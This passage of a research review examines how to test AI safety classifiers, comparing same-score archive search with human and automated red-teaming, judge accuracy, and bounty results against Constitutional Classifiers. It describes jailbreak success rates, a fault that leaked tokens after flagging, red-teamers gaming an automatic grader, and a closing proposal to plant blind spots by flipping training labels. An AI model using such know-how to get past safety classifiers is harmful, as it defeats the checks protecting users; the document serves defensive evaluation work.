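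Suppose the archive holds prompts A and B. Candidate C is 0.2 from A and 0.9 from B, so its value is 0.2, the distance to the nearer prompt. Candidate D is 0.5 from A and 0.6 from B, so its value is 0.5. Both are 0.55 away on average, but D ranks higher because C is close to a prompt the tester already has.

Nobody appears to have published a test of this search. RainbowPlus comes close in one respect, since it admits every sufficiently different prompt above a fixed quality, which amounts to a score band with no upper limit. Shelar and Desell come close in another, by counting the topics of prompts whose quality was between 0.9 and 1.0. A penalised refusal cannot exceed 0.85, so the replies to all these prompts had moderation scores in that band. With one grouping method, 21 groups reached the band and covered 20 topics. With another, 70 ungrouped prompts reached it but covered only seven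 topics, and 34 of them descended from the same starting prompt. Prompts in one score band can thus be very varied or mostly repetitive. Shelar and Desell did not check whether the scores were correct, and the scores were for the replies rather than the prompts.

The choice of distance measure can greatly affect which prompts are grouped together. Shelar and Desell compared a measure based on the overall similarity of two prompts with one based on whether each prompt implies the other. They used each measure with a method that forms groups by linking neighbours, so if A is close to B and B is close to C, all three end up together even when A and C are unrelated. On a test set of 3,139 prompts, 1.7% of grouped prompts were in a group about another topic with the first measure and 80.6% with the second. A same-score search that used a poor measure could likewise store paraphrases as new prompts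 or reject a new subject as a repeat.

Ranking by distance has other drawbacks. Each new prompt changes the values of the stored prompts, so the tester has to keep recalculating them, while ordinary MAP-Elites only compares a candidate with the prompt in one cell. Gibberish is far from every normal prompt, so the search needs a readability test. A narrow band would reject most rewrites, including many that could lead to useful prompts a few steps later. The tester could keep those rewrites in a second archive and use them only as starting points.

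The tester must also decide whether to keep the grid. *Quality and Diversity Optimization* (2017) discusses archives without one, which would suit a search that ranks prompts by distance alone. With a grid, the distance measure may capture the same differences as the descriptors. If distance mostly reflects topic, for example, it will do little to separate prompts within a topic. Pugh, Soros and colleagues (2015) showed in *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity* that the performance of quality-diversity methods depends on how closely the quality measure aligns with the descriptors.

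A simpler design uses the score as a descriptor. With ten topics, ten styles and 20 score bands, the archive has 2,000 cells, and each band holds up to 100 kinds of prompt with the same score. The tester could then read the prompts in one band and judge whether they all deserve that score.

### What a full archive can certify

A classifier may still be unreliable after its owner has filled an archive and fixed every error in it. Samvelyan and colleagues retrained a Llama 2 chatbot on prompts from 12 archives and tested it on prompts from three others. The success rate of those prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when the researchers ran a new search against the retrained chatbot, 39% of the prompts in the final archive succeeded.

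In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (August 2026) worked out what an archive does and does not guarantee. A process reward model scores each step of a solution to a problem, much as a safety classifier scores a text. They edited correct solutions to maths problems so that the final answer was wrong, then looked for edits that raised the score. These are severe cases of under-sensitivity, since the score should have fallen. Their grid had 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds and five sizes of edit.

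Calling a cell of the archive "covered" can mean that the search has visited it, that the search has found an error there, or that the owner has established an upper limit on the remaining error. Only the third meaning supports a guarantee, and storing a prompt in the cell does not establish that limit. The worst error found in a cell is only a lower bound on the worst error that exists there.

Even the third kind of coverage gives no information about the worst case unless it is complete. Shihab and Afrin prove that until an owner has repaired every cell, the largest error may be in one of those left. They illustrate this with a simulated grid of 576 cells whose errors they knew. At several stages of a search, they cut the error in every visited cell to 0.02 and recorded the largest error remaining in the grid.

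| Share of cells repaired | Largest remaining error |
|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.02 |

Coverage limits the average error per cell. With 96% of the cells at an error of 0.02 and the rest at 0.62 or less, that average is at most about 0.04. But it gives every cell the same weight, regardless of how many prompts of that kind users send.

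On a real reward model, with 45 evaluations per solution, MAP-Elites found errors in 40% of the cells, while random edits and trying every cell in turn each found them in 48%. A search for only the largest error found them in 12%. The grid's 25 cells are few enough to test exhaustively, so the result might differ on a larger grid. Retraining on random edits also reduced the errors at least as much as retraining on the archive. Shihab and Afrin conclude that the archive's value lies in the organised record it gives an auditor.

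The archive's record covers only the kinds of edit that someone listed. A new kind has no cell in the archive's grid, so coverage can reach 100% without any test of it. Two texts that belong in the same cell can also differ greatly in meaning, and the stored texts may all be similar in ways the descriptors ignore. Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argues that the best solutions are likely to be close together in the full search space even when they are spread across the grid.

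A wider guarantee requires a distance between texts and a limit on how fast the score can change with distance. The **covering radius** r is the greatest distance from any possible text to its nearest test. If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, then for any text x with nearest test t,

|s(x) − s(t)| ≤ L · r

For example, if scores change by at most 0.5 per unit of distance and every prompt lies within 0.4 units of a tested one, an untested prompt's score differs from that of the nearest tested prompt by at most 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the tested prompt scored 0.30, the untested one must score between 0.10 and 0.50.

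Shihab and Afrin tried a similar calculation on their real archive. They set L to 0.46, a ratio observed in their data, and allowed an error of 0.02 on the tests. They first assumed tests in 5 cells, then in 20, but in both cases some cell was still one unit away from a test, so the limit stayed at 0.02 + 0.46 × 1 = 0.48. It fell to 0.02 only with tests in all 25 cells. They present these figures as an illustration rather than a guarantee, partly because the true L could be higher.

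Achieving a small covering radius for text may take an impractical number of tests. Suppose ten numbers between 0 and 1 describe each text, and the distance between two texts is the largest difference in any one number. A covering radius of 0.1, which means every possible combination of numbers is within 0.1 of a test, would then require 5^10, or about 9.8 million, tests. Models that turn prompts into numbers typically produce hundreds of numbers per prompt, which would require far more tests.

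The limit also applies only to the score, not to its correctness. A classifier that gives every text the same score has L = 0, so one test determines all its scores, right or wrong. Shihab and Afrin limit the error itself, but they consider only edits already known to make a solution wrong, so the correct label never varies. Among ordinary prompts, the correct label can change with a single word, as in the two questions about the cliff-edge railing. If the safe question and the unsafe one both score 0.10, the error jumps from 0.10 to 0.90 between two almost identical texts. To limit errors across such pairs, the tester would need a distance that reflects meaning. Such a distance is as hard to construct as a correct classifier, as Tramèr and colleagues proved for images.

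## Deciding which members of a family are misjudged

A same-score family can be evidence of a flaw only after something other than the classifier has judged its members. If 200 prompts score about 0.10, below a threshold of 0.50, the classifier may be right about all of them or may have missed 20 harmful ones, and the scores would be the same either way.

The reference judgment can come from people or from a model judge, a language model asked to label the text. Either can follow a written policy that defines harm. The tester can also run the family through other classifiers and look for prompts that they label differently. OmniInput relies on human labels, but human labeling is slow and expensive. Model judges and other classifiers are cheaper, but they can repeat the mistakes of the classifier being tested.

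### Showing matched inputs to people

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used people to check inputs that a network treats alike. A **model metamer** is an input made to produce almost the same activity as a natural image or sound at a chosen stage of a network. The researchers started from random noise and adjusted it in 24,000 small steps until the network's activity matched its activity for a photograph. They kept the result only if the match was far closer than chance, judged against a million random pairs of training examples, and the network put it in the same class as the photograph.

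The researchers used 400 photographs, 25 in each of 16 categories such as dog, car and chair. Online participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then picked a category. The main test had 22 participants and five networks, and a second had 21 participants and five networks trained on larger datasets. They mixed in natural photographs and excluded anyone who missed more than one of 16 very easy images.

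For all ten networks, people recognised fewer metamers when the activity was matched at later stages. At the last stages, their accuracy was close to the 6% expected from guessing. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people recognised 89% of natural photographs, and the online participants did at least as well. In a parallel test with two speech networks, twenty participants tried to identify a word from 793 options, and their success also fell sharply at late stages.

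Among 25 adversarially trained image networks, a network's resistance to attack did not reliably predict how its metamers would look to people (the correlation was 0.31, which was not statistically significant). A tester therefore cannot use a robustness score instead of asking people.

Someone testing a safety classifier could copy much of this design. Labellers would judge each prompt on its own, without seeing its score, and some prompts would have known labels to check that the labellers were paying attention. The results apply less well to safety classifiers, because many late-stage metamers look like noise rather than anything a user would send.

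Some inputs, such as graphs, are hard for people to judge. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* replaced human labels with numerical measures of similarity between graphs, so its conclusions depend on how well those measures reflect meaning. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025) worked in the opposite direction from Feather and colleagues, altering an image in several ways and using participants' answers to find the point at which people could tell it from the original. A test for over-sensitivity needs this information about which changes people don't notice.

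### One model's quirks and shared errors

Other networks usually failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard network too. Across 219 stages of the image networks, Feather and colleagues found a strong correlation between how often people recognised the metamers and how often other networks did. Much of what a network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network. If a safety classifier gives a harmful prompt a low score because of such a quirk, a different classifier may well score it high, so a tester can use disagreements between classifiers to choose which prompts to read.

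Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried to prevent images from exploiting the quirks of a single network. They matched each image to the activity of several networks, switching to the next network every ten steps. They then tested the images on about 25 networks they had not used to make them. For images matched at late layers, average accuracy was 42%, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments.

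The result depended on the type of network. Groups of convolutional networks, which slide small filters over a picture, produced images that other networks recognised well, but groups of adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often misclassified. Models of one design can evidently share a quirk, so a tester should compare classifiers with different designs and training data. Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with networks, not people, so their test could not detect an error that all the networks made.

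Comparing safety classifiers has the same limit. Suppose two classifiers each misjudge 10 of 100 prompts. If their errors are independent, they will both misjudge about one prompt, and their disagreements will include about nine of the first classifier's ten errors. If they share six errors, their disagreements will include only four of those ten, because they agree about the other six.

There is good evidence that language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best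 single model was right on 90.5%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found the same problem in four models that judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. Judges with an overall accuracy of 51% to 59% were right on only 17% to 30% of the replies that the other three had all misjudged. If their errors had been independent, their accuracy on these replies would have been about the same as their overall accuracy. For some harmful requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, likewise concludes that agreement among model judges is not sufficient validation.

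### Why most flags can be false

Even an accurate judge produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a classifier misjudges 20 of a family's 1,000 members. A judge catches 90% of these errors, or 18, but wrongly flags 10% of the other 980 members, or 98. Only 16% of the 116 members it flags are real errors.

Having a second judge label the 116 flagged prompts helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first judge's. With the same error rates, it would confirm about 16 of the 18 real errors and 10 of the 98 false alarms. The second judge helps much less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

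| Group | Misjudged | Correctly judged | Total | Share that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole family | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Flagged by the first judge | 18 | 98 | 116 | 16% |
| Flagged by both, with independent errors | 16 | 10 | 26 | 62% |
| Flagged by both, if the second repeats half of the false alarms | 16 | 49 | 65 | 25% |

A person is a good choice for the second label, because people are less likely than another language model to share the first judge's errors, and they have to read only the 116 flagged prompts instead of all 1,000. But relabeling the flagged prompts cannot find the two errors that the first judge missed. To look for those, the tester also needs people to label a random sample of the other 884 prompts.

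A tester who wants only the number of errors can correct for the judge's mistakes. Let θ be the true share of misjudged members, q₁ the share of these that the judge flags, and q₀ the share of correctly judged members that it leaves alone. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the share p that the judge flags is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

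θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, this is (0.116 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.016 / 0.8 = 0.02, which is the correct share. The formula does not show which 20 prompts are misjudged, and when errors are rare, a small mistake in q₀ changes the estimate a lot. If the tester had put q₀ at 0.89 instead of 0.90, the estimate would have been 8 errors, and at 0.91 it would have been 32. Measuring q₀ with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 900 prompts that people have confirmed as correctly judged.

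*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because its denominator is close to zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect in a commercial AI agent. When such a judge flags almost nothing, that is very little evidence about the true error rate.

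q₀ and q₁ should come from the family itself, since a judge may do worse there than on a public benchmark. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes a similar point about content on online platforms. If the judge errs more often on high-risk items, error rates from a convenient test set will give the wrong correction.

### How accurate model judges are

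When the classifier calls a whole family "safe", the misjudged members are the harmful ones, so figures for how well judges recognise harm apply directly. On ordinary material, recent judges perform about as well as the one in the example. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a judge with people who labelled 500 chatbot replies without seeing its answers. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 unsafe replies, but also 43 (14%) of the 314 safe ones, often because of their topic.

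*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that the judge was 86.6% accurate on an existing collection of hateful and harmless texts, and 91.3% accurate on a sample of 900 newer ones. It found 92% of the hateful texts in each set. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 18% of the harmless texts in the first set and 9% in the second.

Human labels are also imperfect, which limits how high a judge can score. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two model judges agreed with three human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another. The correlations for final replies were 0.82 and 0.78. That check covered only 80 examples, too few to show where the judges fail.

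Judges do much worse on replies to prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled 6,642 replies from four chatbots. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the four judges tested were on average only slightly better than chance. Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. On one chatbot's replies, a judge ranked a harmful reply above a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

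This probably exaggerates how bad the judges are in general. People labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged, which removed most of the easy refusals. By the paper's counts, 1,437 of these flagged replies, or 22%, were harmful (the percentages printed beside the counts appear to be swapped). The other 78% were false alarms, so the base-rate problem does occur in practice. A family produced by a search may contain similarly unusual texts, so a judge's benchmark accuracy may not hold for it.

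A model judge's accuracy also varies with style and subject. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing the style of harmful replies could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. A model judge is therefore a weak check on a family full of financial jargon, which guard models also have trouble with.

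### Judges that do not follow the policy

A written policy is meant to make every labeller apply the same definition of harm. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) used two altered policies to test whether 13 model judges follow the policy they are given. One policy made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. The other made even neutral information about a harmful topic unsafe. In a multilingual test, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed, but the judges changed only about 5%.

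The judges were about as accurate without the standard policy as with it. They had evidently learned a definition of harm in training and mostly kept using it. When the researchers replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to altered policies, so they could understand those policies. They were better at using new facts. Explanations of recent slang and events raised their average F1 score by 0.06.

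An owner with an unusual policy can test a judge on prompts where that policy and a typical one require different labels. If the judge gives the typical labels, it will report errors where the classifier is following the owner's policy.

### CorrectGuard

Privacy rules may prevent an owner from reading users' prompts. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) built models that estimate whether each of a guard model's verdicts is correct. These models receive the prompt and the verdict, but not the guard's score or internal activity, and they learn from labeled public datasets.

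The researchers tested three guards on 13 datasets of harmful requests, attempts to manipulate a model, and harmless prompts. Each time, they left one dataset out of the estimator's training data and tested the estimator on it. The most accurate estimators used GPT-5.4 with ten examples of the guard's past verdicts. The table gives the best estimator's results for each guard, averaged over the datasets.

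| Guard model | Guard's accuracy | Estimator's accuracy | Share of its flags that were real errors | Share of the guard's errors it found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 58% | 84% | 75% | 72% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 57% | 61% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69% | 83% | 74% | 62% |

An estimator that called every verdict correct would be as accurate as the guard, so the gains are substantial. But they are uneven, and for Qwen3Guard the best estimator beat that simple rule on only 6 of the 13 datasets.

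These guards were wrong on 31% to 42% of prompts, far more than the 2% in the family with 20 errors in 1,000. If the estimator for gpt-oss-safeguard kept roughly the same error rates in that family, only about one in eight of its flags would be a real error.

The probabilities that some of the estimators give for a verdict being correct are unreliable on new data. Even in the best case, they differed from the actual accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using the estimates to rank verdicts, not to calculate a guard's overall accuracy. In one of their best results, the fifth of verdicts with the highest estimates were correct about 37 percentage points more often than the fifth with the lowest.

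Such a ranking could help a tester decide which members of a same-score family to check first, but it might work less well within a family. On average, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 49% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged only 6% of harmless ones, so part of an estimator's advantage may have come from rating "unsafe" verdicts as more reliable than "safe" ones. That difference can't help rank the members of a family that all received the same verdict. Faulkner and colleagues did not test this case.

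### Texts on which careful people disagree

Some texts have no label that all careful readers accept. In *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 bilingual annotators checked 3,000 chatbot replies, most of them in South Asian languages, and could answer "ambiguous". A senior reviewer then decided the final labels. A tester who keeps only those final labels can't see which replies were in dispute.

The study also compared the human labels with GPT-4o's. Agreement was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.67 when near misses, such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe", counted as partial agreement. *IndicSafe* says this suggests that many of the differences were borderline cases, but an increase this small is weak evidence.

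A tester should find out why the labellers disagree about a text before calling it disputed. If one of them misread it, a second reading will resolve the disagreement. If the policy doesn't cover the case, the policy's owner can amend it and have the text labelled again. The remaining disagreements reflect different views of harm. Alloula and colleagues give the example of a request about alcohol that is unsafe by the standards of many Arabic-speaking countries but acceptable elsewhere.

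The tester can separately report the texts that labellers disagree about, along with how they voted. Suppose that in a family of 200 texts, the labellers agree that the classifier judged 170 correctly and 12 wrongly, and disagree about 18. The error rate is between 6% (12 of 200) and 15% (30 of 200). The 18 disputed texts do not count as a blind spot, because any verdict on them would be wrong by some labellers' standards. But if the classifier's verdicts on them nearly always match those of the same group of labellers, its owner should know.

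### From separate errors to a blind spot

To show a blind spot, the tester has to propose a feature that some of the confirmed errors share and then test it on new prompts. Suppose 6 of 18 missed prompts use financial jargon to ask for help with misleading investors. The tester writes 40 new harmful requests in jargon and 40 that ask for the same things in plain words, and has people confirm that all 80 are harmful. If the classifier misses 15 of the jargon requests and 2 of the plain ones, it has a blind spot for harmful requests in financial jargon. If it misses 2 of each, jargon was probably not the cause.

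New prompts are necessary because almost any list of errors contains some pattern by chance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* shows how selection can inflate a result. Judges' accuracy varied widely from one harmful request to another, so the researchers kept the 41 requests on which the judges did best. Average accuracy rose from below 60% to 70%, but some rise was inevitable because they used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement.

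Software can suggest groups of similar prompts, but people should read the results. A poor measure of similarity can mix unrelated topics, as one did in Shelar and Desell's comparison.

A single misjudged prompt may be an isolated error, since a classifier that is right 99% of the time still makes about ten errors in every 1,000 prompts. To check, the tester can change the prompt's subject, wording, length and layout one at a time while keeping it harmful. If each of these changes corrects the verdict, the error probably depends on the exact text. If the error persists until the tester removes one feature, that feature is worth testing in new prompts.

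## Comparing same-score search with red-teaming

With either method, people have to label the errors and sort them into groups. The choice between same-score search and red-teaming therefore depends on which errors each method finds and the resources needed to find them.

### What each method does best

A red-teamer usually starts with an idea for making the classifier fail, such as changing the style of a request, and tests whether it works. In same-score search, the tester chooses only a score, a space of texts and a measure of variety, and does not have to guess how the classifier fails.

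Being able to choose which scores to search is most useful for finding confident errors. Suppose a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 gives a harmful prompt a score of 0.02. An owner who reviews only borderline cases, such as those scored between 0.4 and 0.6, will never see it, but a tester can search the band from 0.01 to 0.03 as easily as any other. If the tester draws texts from that band at random and labels them, the tester can also estimate what share of the band the classifier misjudges.

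The tester's expectations still affect what the search finds. If the tester measures variety by topic, the search will produce new topics but perhaps never a new language. A low-score band also consists mostly of harmless text that the classifier has judged correctly, so people may have to label hundreds of prompts to find one error.

Red-teamers can focus on the failures that matter, such as help with weapons, and ignore mild rudeness. When the classifier blocks one attempt, they can try something else and build on whatever partly worked. Human red-teamers write prompts that a determined user might send, whereas many of the texts a same-score search produces are gibberish or unlikely to occur.

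Red-teaming also tests the whole system, not just the classifier's score. In a test of Anthropic's classifiers, one report appeared to show a complete bypass. The cause was a software fault that let users receive up to 128 more tokens of a reply after the classifier had flagged it. A search over scores could not have found this fault, because the classifier had scored the reply correctly.

Red-teamers who look for ways past a classifier have little reason to report false alarms. With a same-score search, testers can use the same method to look for both kinds of error, choosing a score band above the threshold to look for false alarms or below it to look for missed harm.

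### Measures for a fair comparison

Red-teaming studies often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the system fail. This rate is a poor basis for comparing red-teaming with same-score search, because 100 rewordings of one trick can all succeed and still reveal only one blind spot. It is better to count distinct blind spots, confirming each one by testing its supposed cause on new prompts that people have labelled.

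The table uses invented figures to show how the result can depend on the measure.

| Measure | Red-teaming | Same-score search |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the classifier | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Human labels | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Misjudged prompts | 400 | 120 |
| Distinct confirmed blind spots | 8 | 12 |
| Blind spots per 100,000 queries | 8 | 3 |
| Blind spots per 1,000 labels | 8 | 12 |
| Severe blind spots | 6 | 3 |
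| Blind spots with realistic prompts | 7 | 5 |
| Previously unknown types | 2 of 8 (25%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

Red-teaming uses queries more efficiently here, while same-score search uses labels more efficiently. Labels are usually the larger cost for the classifier's owner, who can run it cheaply. An outside evaluator who pays for each query may care more about limiting queries.

The tester needs to define severity, realism and novelty in advance. For severity, people can rate the harm that would follow if the wrong verdict stood. For realism, they can judge whether a user might plausibly send the prompt, with real prompts mixed in as a check. For novelty, the owner can list every known type of failure before the test, and a reviewer can then compare each blind spot with the list without knowing which method found it.

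Both methods also need the same budget for a fair comparison, because the rate of discovery falls as a search goes on. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured this in ordinary software by running automatic tests on almost 300 programs. They then scaled the timings to calculate what more machines would achieve. Twice as many machines would find the same bugs in half the time, but a linear increase in the number of new bugs found in a fixed time would require exponentially more machines.

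If blind spots follow the same pattern, a short test can look much more efficient than a long one. Suppose a method finds its first blind spot after 1,000 queries and another each time the number of queries doubles. After 64,000 queries it has found seven, or about one per 9,100 queries. Comparing its first 1,000 queries with an identical method's first 64,000 would make it look nine times as efficient. Testers should therefore record how many blind spots each method has found at several query counts.

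### Automated attacks and unfamiliar kinds of harm

One argument for same-score search is that automated red-teaming tends to repeat known kinds of attack. *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (Lal, Lahoti and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Google's Perspective toxicity classifier. It used CivilComments, a collection of forum comments that people had labelled for five types of toxicity: identity attacks, insults, threats, obscenity and sexually explicit language.

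The researchers held out one type at a time. They took 25 toxic comments that were not of that type and had several generators rewrite them. They then measured what share of the rewritten comments Perspective classified as non-toxic, what share belonged to the held-out type, and what share met both conditions.

Three of the generators (EDA, WordNet and CLARE) replace or rearrange words. Polyjuice uses the language model GPT-2 to make controlled changes, such as adding a negation. The other three use Google's much larger PaLM 2. Rewrite prompts the model to make the toxicity harder to detect, and Self-Refine first prompts it to explain why the comment is toxic. Discover-Adapt, the researchers' own method, uses PaLM 2 to suggest further kinds of toxicity and rewrite the comment to fit one of them. The table gives the results with identity attacks held out.

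| Generator | Fooled Perspective | Showed the held-out type | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDA | 2.0% | 12.0% | 0% |
| WordNet | 6.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| CLARE | 8.0% | 16.0% | 0% |
| Polyjuice | 43.6% | 7.4% | 2.8% |
| Rewrite | 48.2% | 7.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-Refine | 57.2% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Discover-Adapt | 21.6% | 26.0% | 5.0% |

Self-Refine fooled the classifier most often, but none of its successful comments was an identity attack, so a high attack success rate did not mean that a generator had found anything new. For the other four types, Lal and colleagues report results for one generator of each kind (WordNet, Polyjuice and Discover-Adapt). The best result on both conditions was 5.4% for threats, 3.6% for insults, 3.5% for sexually explicit comments and 2.0% for obscenity.

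These low figures may reflect Perspective's ability to recognise the held-out type as well as the generators' limited ability to produce it. The type was missing from the starting comments, but it was not necessarily new to Perspective. When obscenity was held out, 47.8% of Polyjuice's comments fooled the classifier and 13.8% were obscene, but only 0.8% were both. Perspective therefore missed about 6% of the obscene comments and 55% of the rest.

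The measurements are also rough. PaLM 2 classified each comment's type, and its accuracy ranged from 76% for insults to 86% for sexually explicit comments, on samples in which half the comments were of the type being tested. If all its mistakes on insults were misses, it missed about 47% of insults, and their true share could be almost twice the reported one. If the mistakes were all false alarms, the true share could be lower. PaLM 2 also generated many of the comments it classified. Each percentage is an average over samples of 50 comments, so 5% is two or three comments per sample.

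The success rate is also accurate only if every rewritten comment is still toxic. Lal and colleagues quote one, "This is insane, lock up Maryland instead!", which PaLM 2 made by removing a swear word. Perspective could reasonably let that comment through.

The experiment is good evidence that automated generators tend to stay close to their starting examples. Shelar and Desell provide further evidence, since variety declined during all five of their searches. Archives can counteract this decline by keeping one prompt of each listed kind. Lal and colleagues did not test a same-score search, so it is unknown whether one would have done better than 5%.

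### Human red-teaming of guarded systems

Some of the largest published tests with human red-teamers were run on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic trains these classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field, such as chemical or biological weapons. A universal jailbreak is more like a blind spot than a single missed prompt is, because it works on many different questions.

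Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for each report. About 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. The researchers gave participants ten forbidden questions and counted an answer as a success if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

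No report succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report succeeded on more than five. Results varied widely by question. Only four reports obtained an answer to the hardest one, compared with more than 30 for the easiest.

The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, so a red-teaming result means little without a false-alarm rate. Sharma and colleagues later trained a more practical version focused on chemical weapons. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It also blocked more than 95% of a fixed collection of new attacks, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%. A fixed collection is easier to withstand than people who adapt their attacks.

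Many of the best-scoring reports came from exploiting the automatic grader rather than the classifiers, for example with long answers that matched the grader's checklist but weren't very useful. Sharma and colleagues think these answers were much less helpful than their grades imply. Rainbow Teaming's archives also contained prompts that the judge had assessed wrongly.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four later systems. It counted a strategy as a high-risk failure if the strategy obtained answers with at least half the usual detail to more than five of eight questions.

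| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk failures | Failures per 100,000 queries | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads each reply with its prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
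| Final system, which also uses the main model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours testing the final system, and the only high-risk failure took 30 hours to find. No strategy got the system to answer all eight questions. The system refused far less traffic than the 2025 prototype, so it did not get this result by blocking almost everything.

The ranking of the four systems is less certain. If the final system had the same failure rate as the two-stage system above it in the table, a test of 198,000 queries would still produce at most one failure about 48% of the time. Even at the weakest system's failure rate, this would happen about 12% of the time. These calculations treat queries as independent, which understates the uncertainty, because one person may send thousands of queries while developing a single strategy. The researchers also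 changed the rewards and four of the eight questions between tests.

A search can also miss failures that a stronger one finds. The bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

These tests show how hard it was for capable people to get past the classifiers, which is what an owner worried about weapons most needs to know. They leave open how many blind spots each classifier has and whether same-score search would have found the same ones with fewer resources.

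### People against a classifier, and a sample from every score

In the closest direct comparison, *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost tested two classifiers that scored web pages, one for hate speech and one for adult content. They paid members of the public up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier misjudged, with larger rewards for more confident errors. For comparison, they divided the range of scores into equal bands, drew the same number of pages from each, and had people label them.

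This second method is a simple form of same-score search. It covers every score but does not look for variety within a band.

| Classifier | Errors among pages that people submitted | Errors among pages sampled by score |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |
| Adult content | More than 25% | 16% |

The difference in the kind of error matters more. Of the errors that people found, 25% were offensive pages that the classifier rated harmless with 100% confidence. Most of the errors from sampling were close to the threshold. This counts against one of the main arguments for same-score search, that it finds confident errors. Sampling can find them in principle, but they are rare among the many pages that the classifier correctly rates harmless with high confidence.

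Purely random sampling would be far slower. Attenberg and colleagues calculate that if one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier catches 95% of it, people would have to label about 20,000 pages to find one it missed.

The researchers also checked whether the errors formed groups. They trained a new model on the errors that people had found, to separate missed offensive pages from false alarms. The model did this well, which suggests that the errors followed patterns. A similar model trained on the errors from sampling was less accurate, and each model did poorly on errors from the other method. The two methods had evidently found different kinds of failure, so using both would have revealed more than either alone.

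The error rates favour the human searchers regardless of skill, because they saw the classifier's verdict immediately and could discard a page before submitting it. The 27% therefore leaves out their failed attempts. The comparison is reasonable per page checked by a trusted judge, but not per query. The patterns might partly reflect where people looked, since searchers given the same task may have searched similar websites. The classifiers were also much simpler than today's guard models.

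### A controlled experiment

A more informative experiment would use a modern guard model and plant blind spots in it, so that the researchers know what there is to find. It could work as follows:

1. Make five versions of an open guard model, each with 12 planted blind spots. To plant one, choose a group of related prompts, such as harmless questions about beekeeping, and reverse their labels in the training data. Half the groups should cause false alarms and half missed harm, with a range of sizes and severity.
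2. Check on separate prompts that each version misjudges its planted groups and is otherwise about as accurate as the original.
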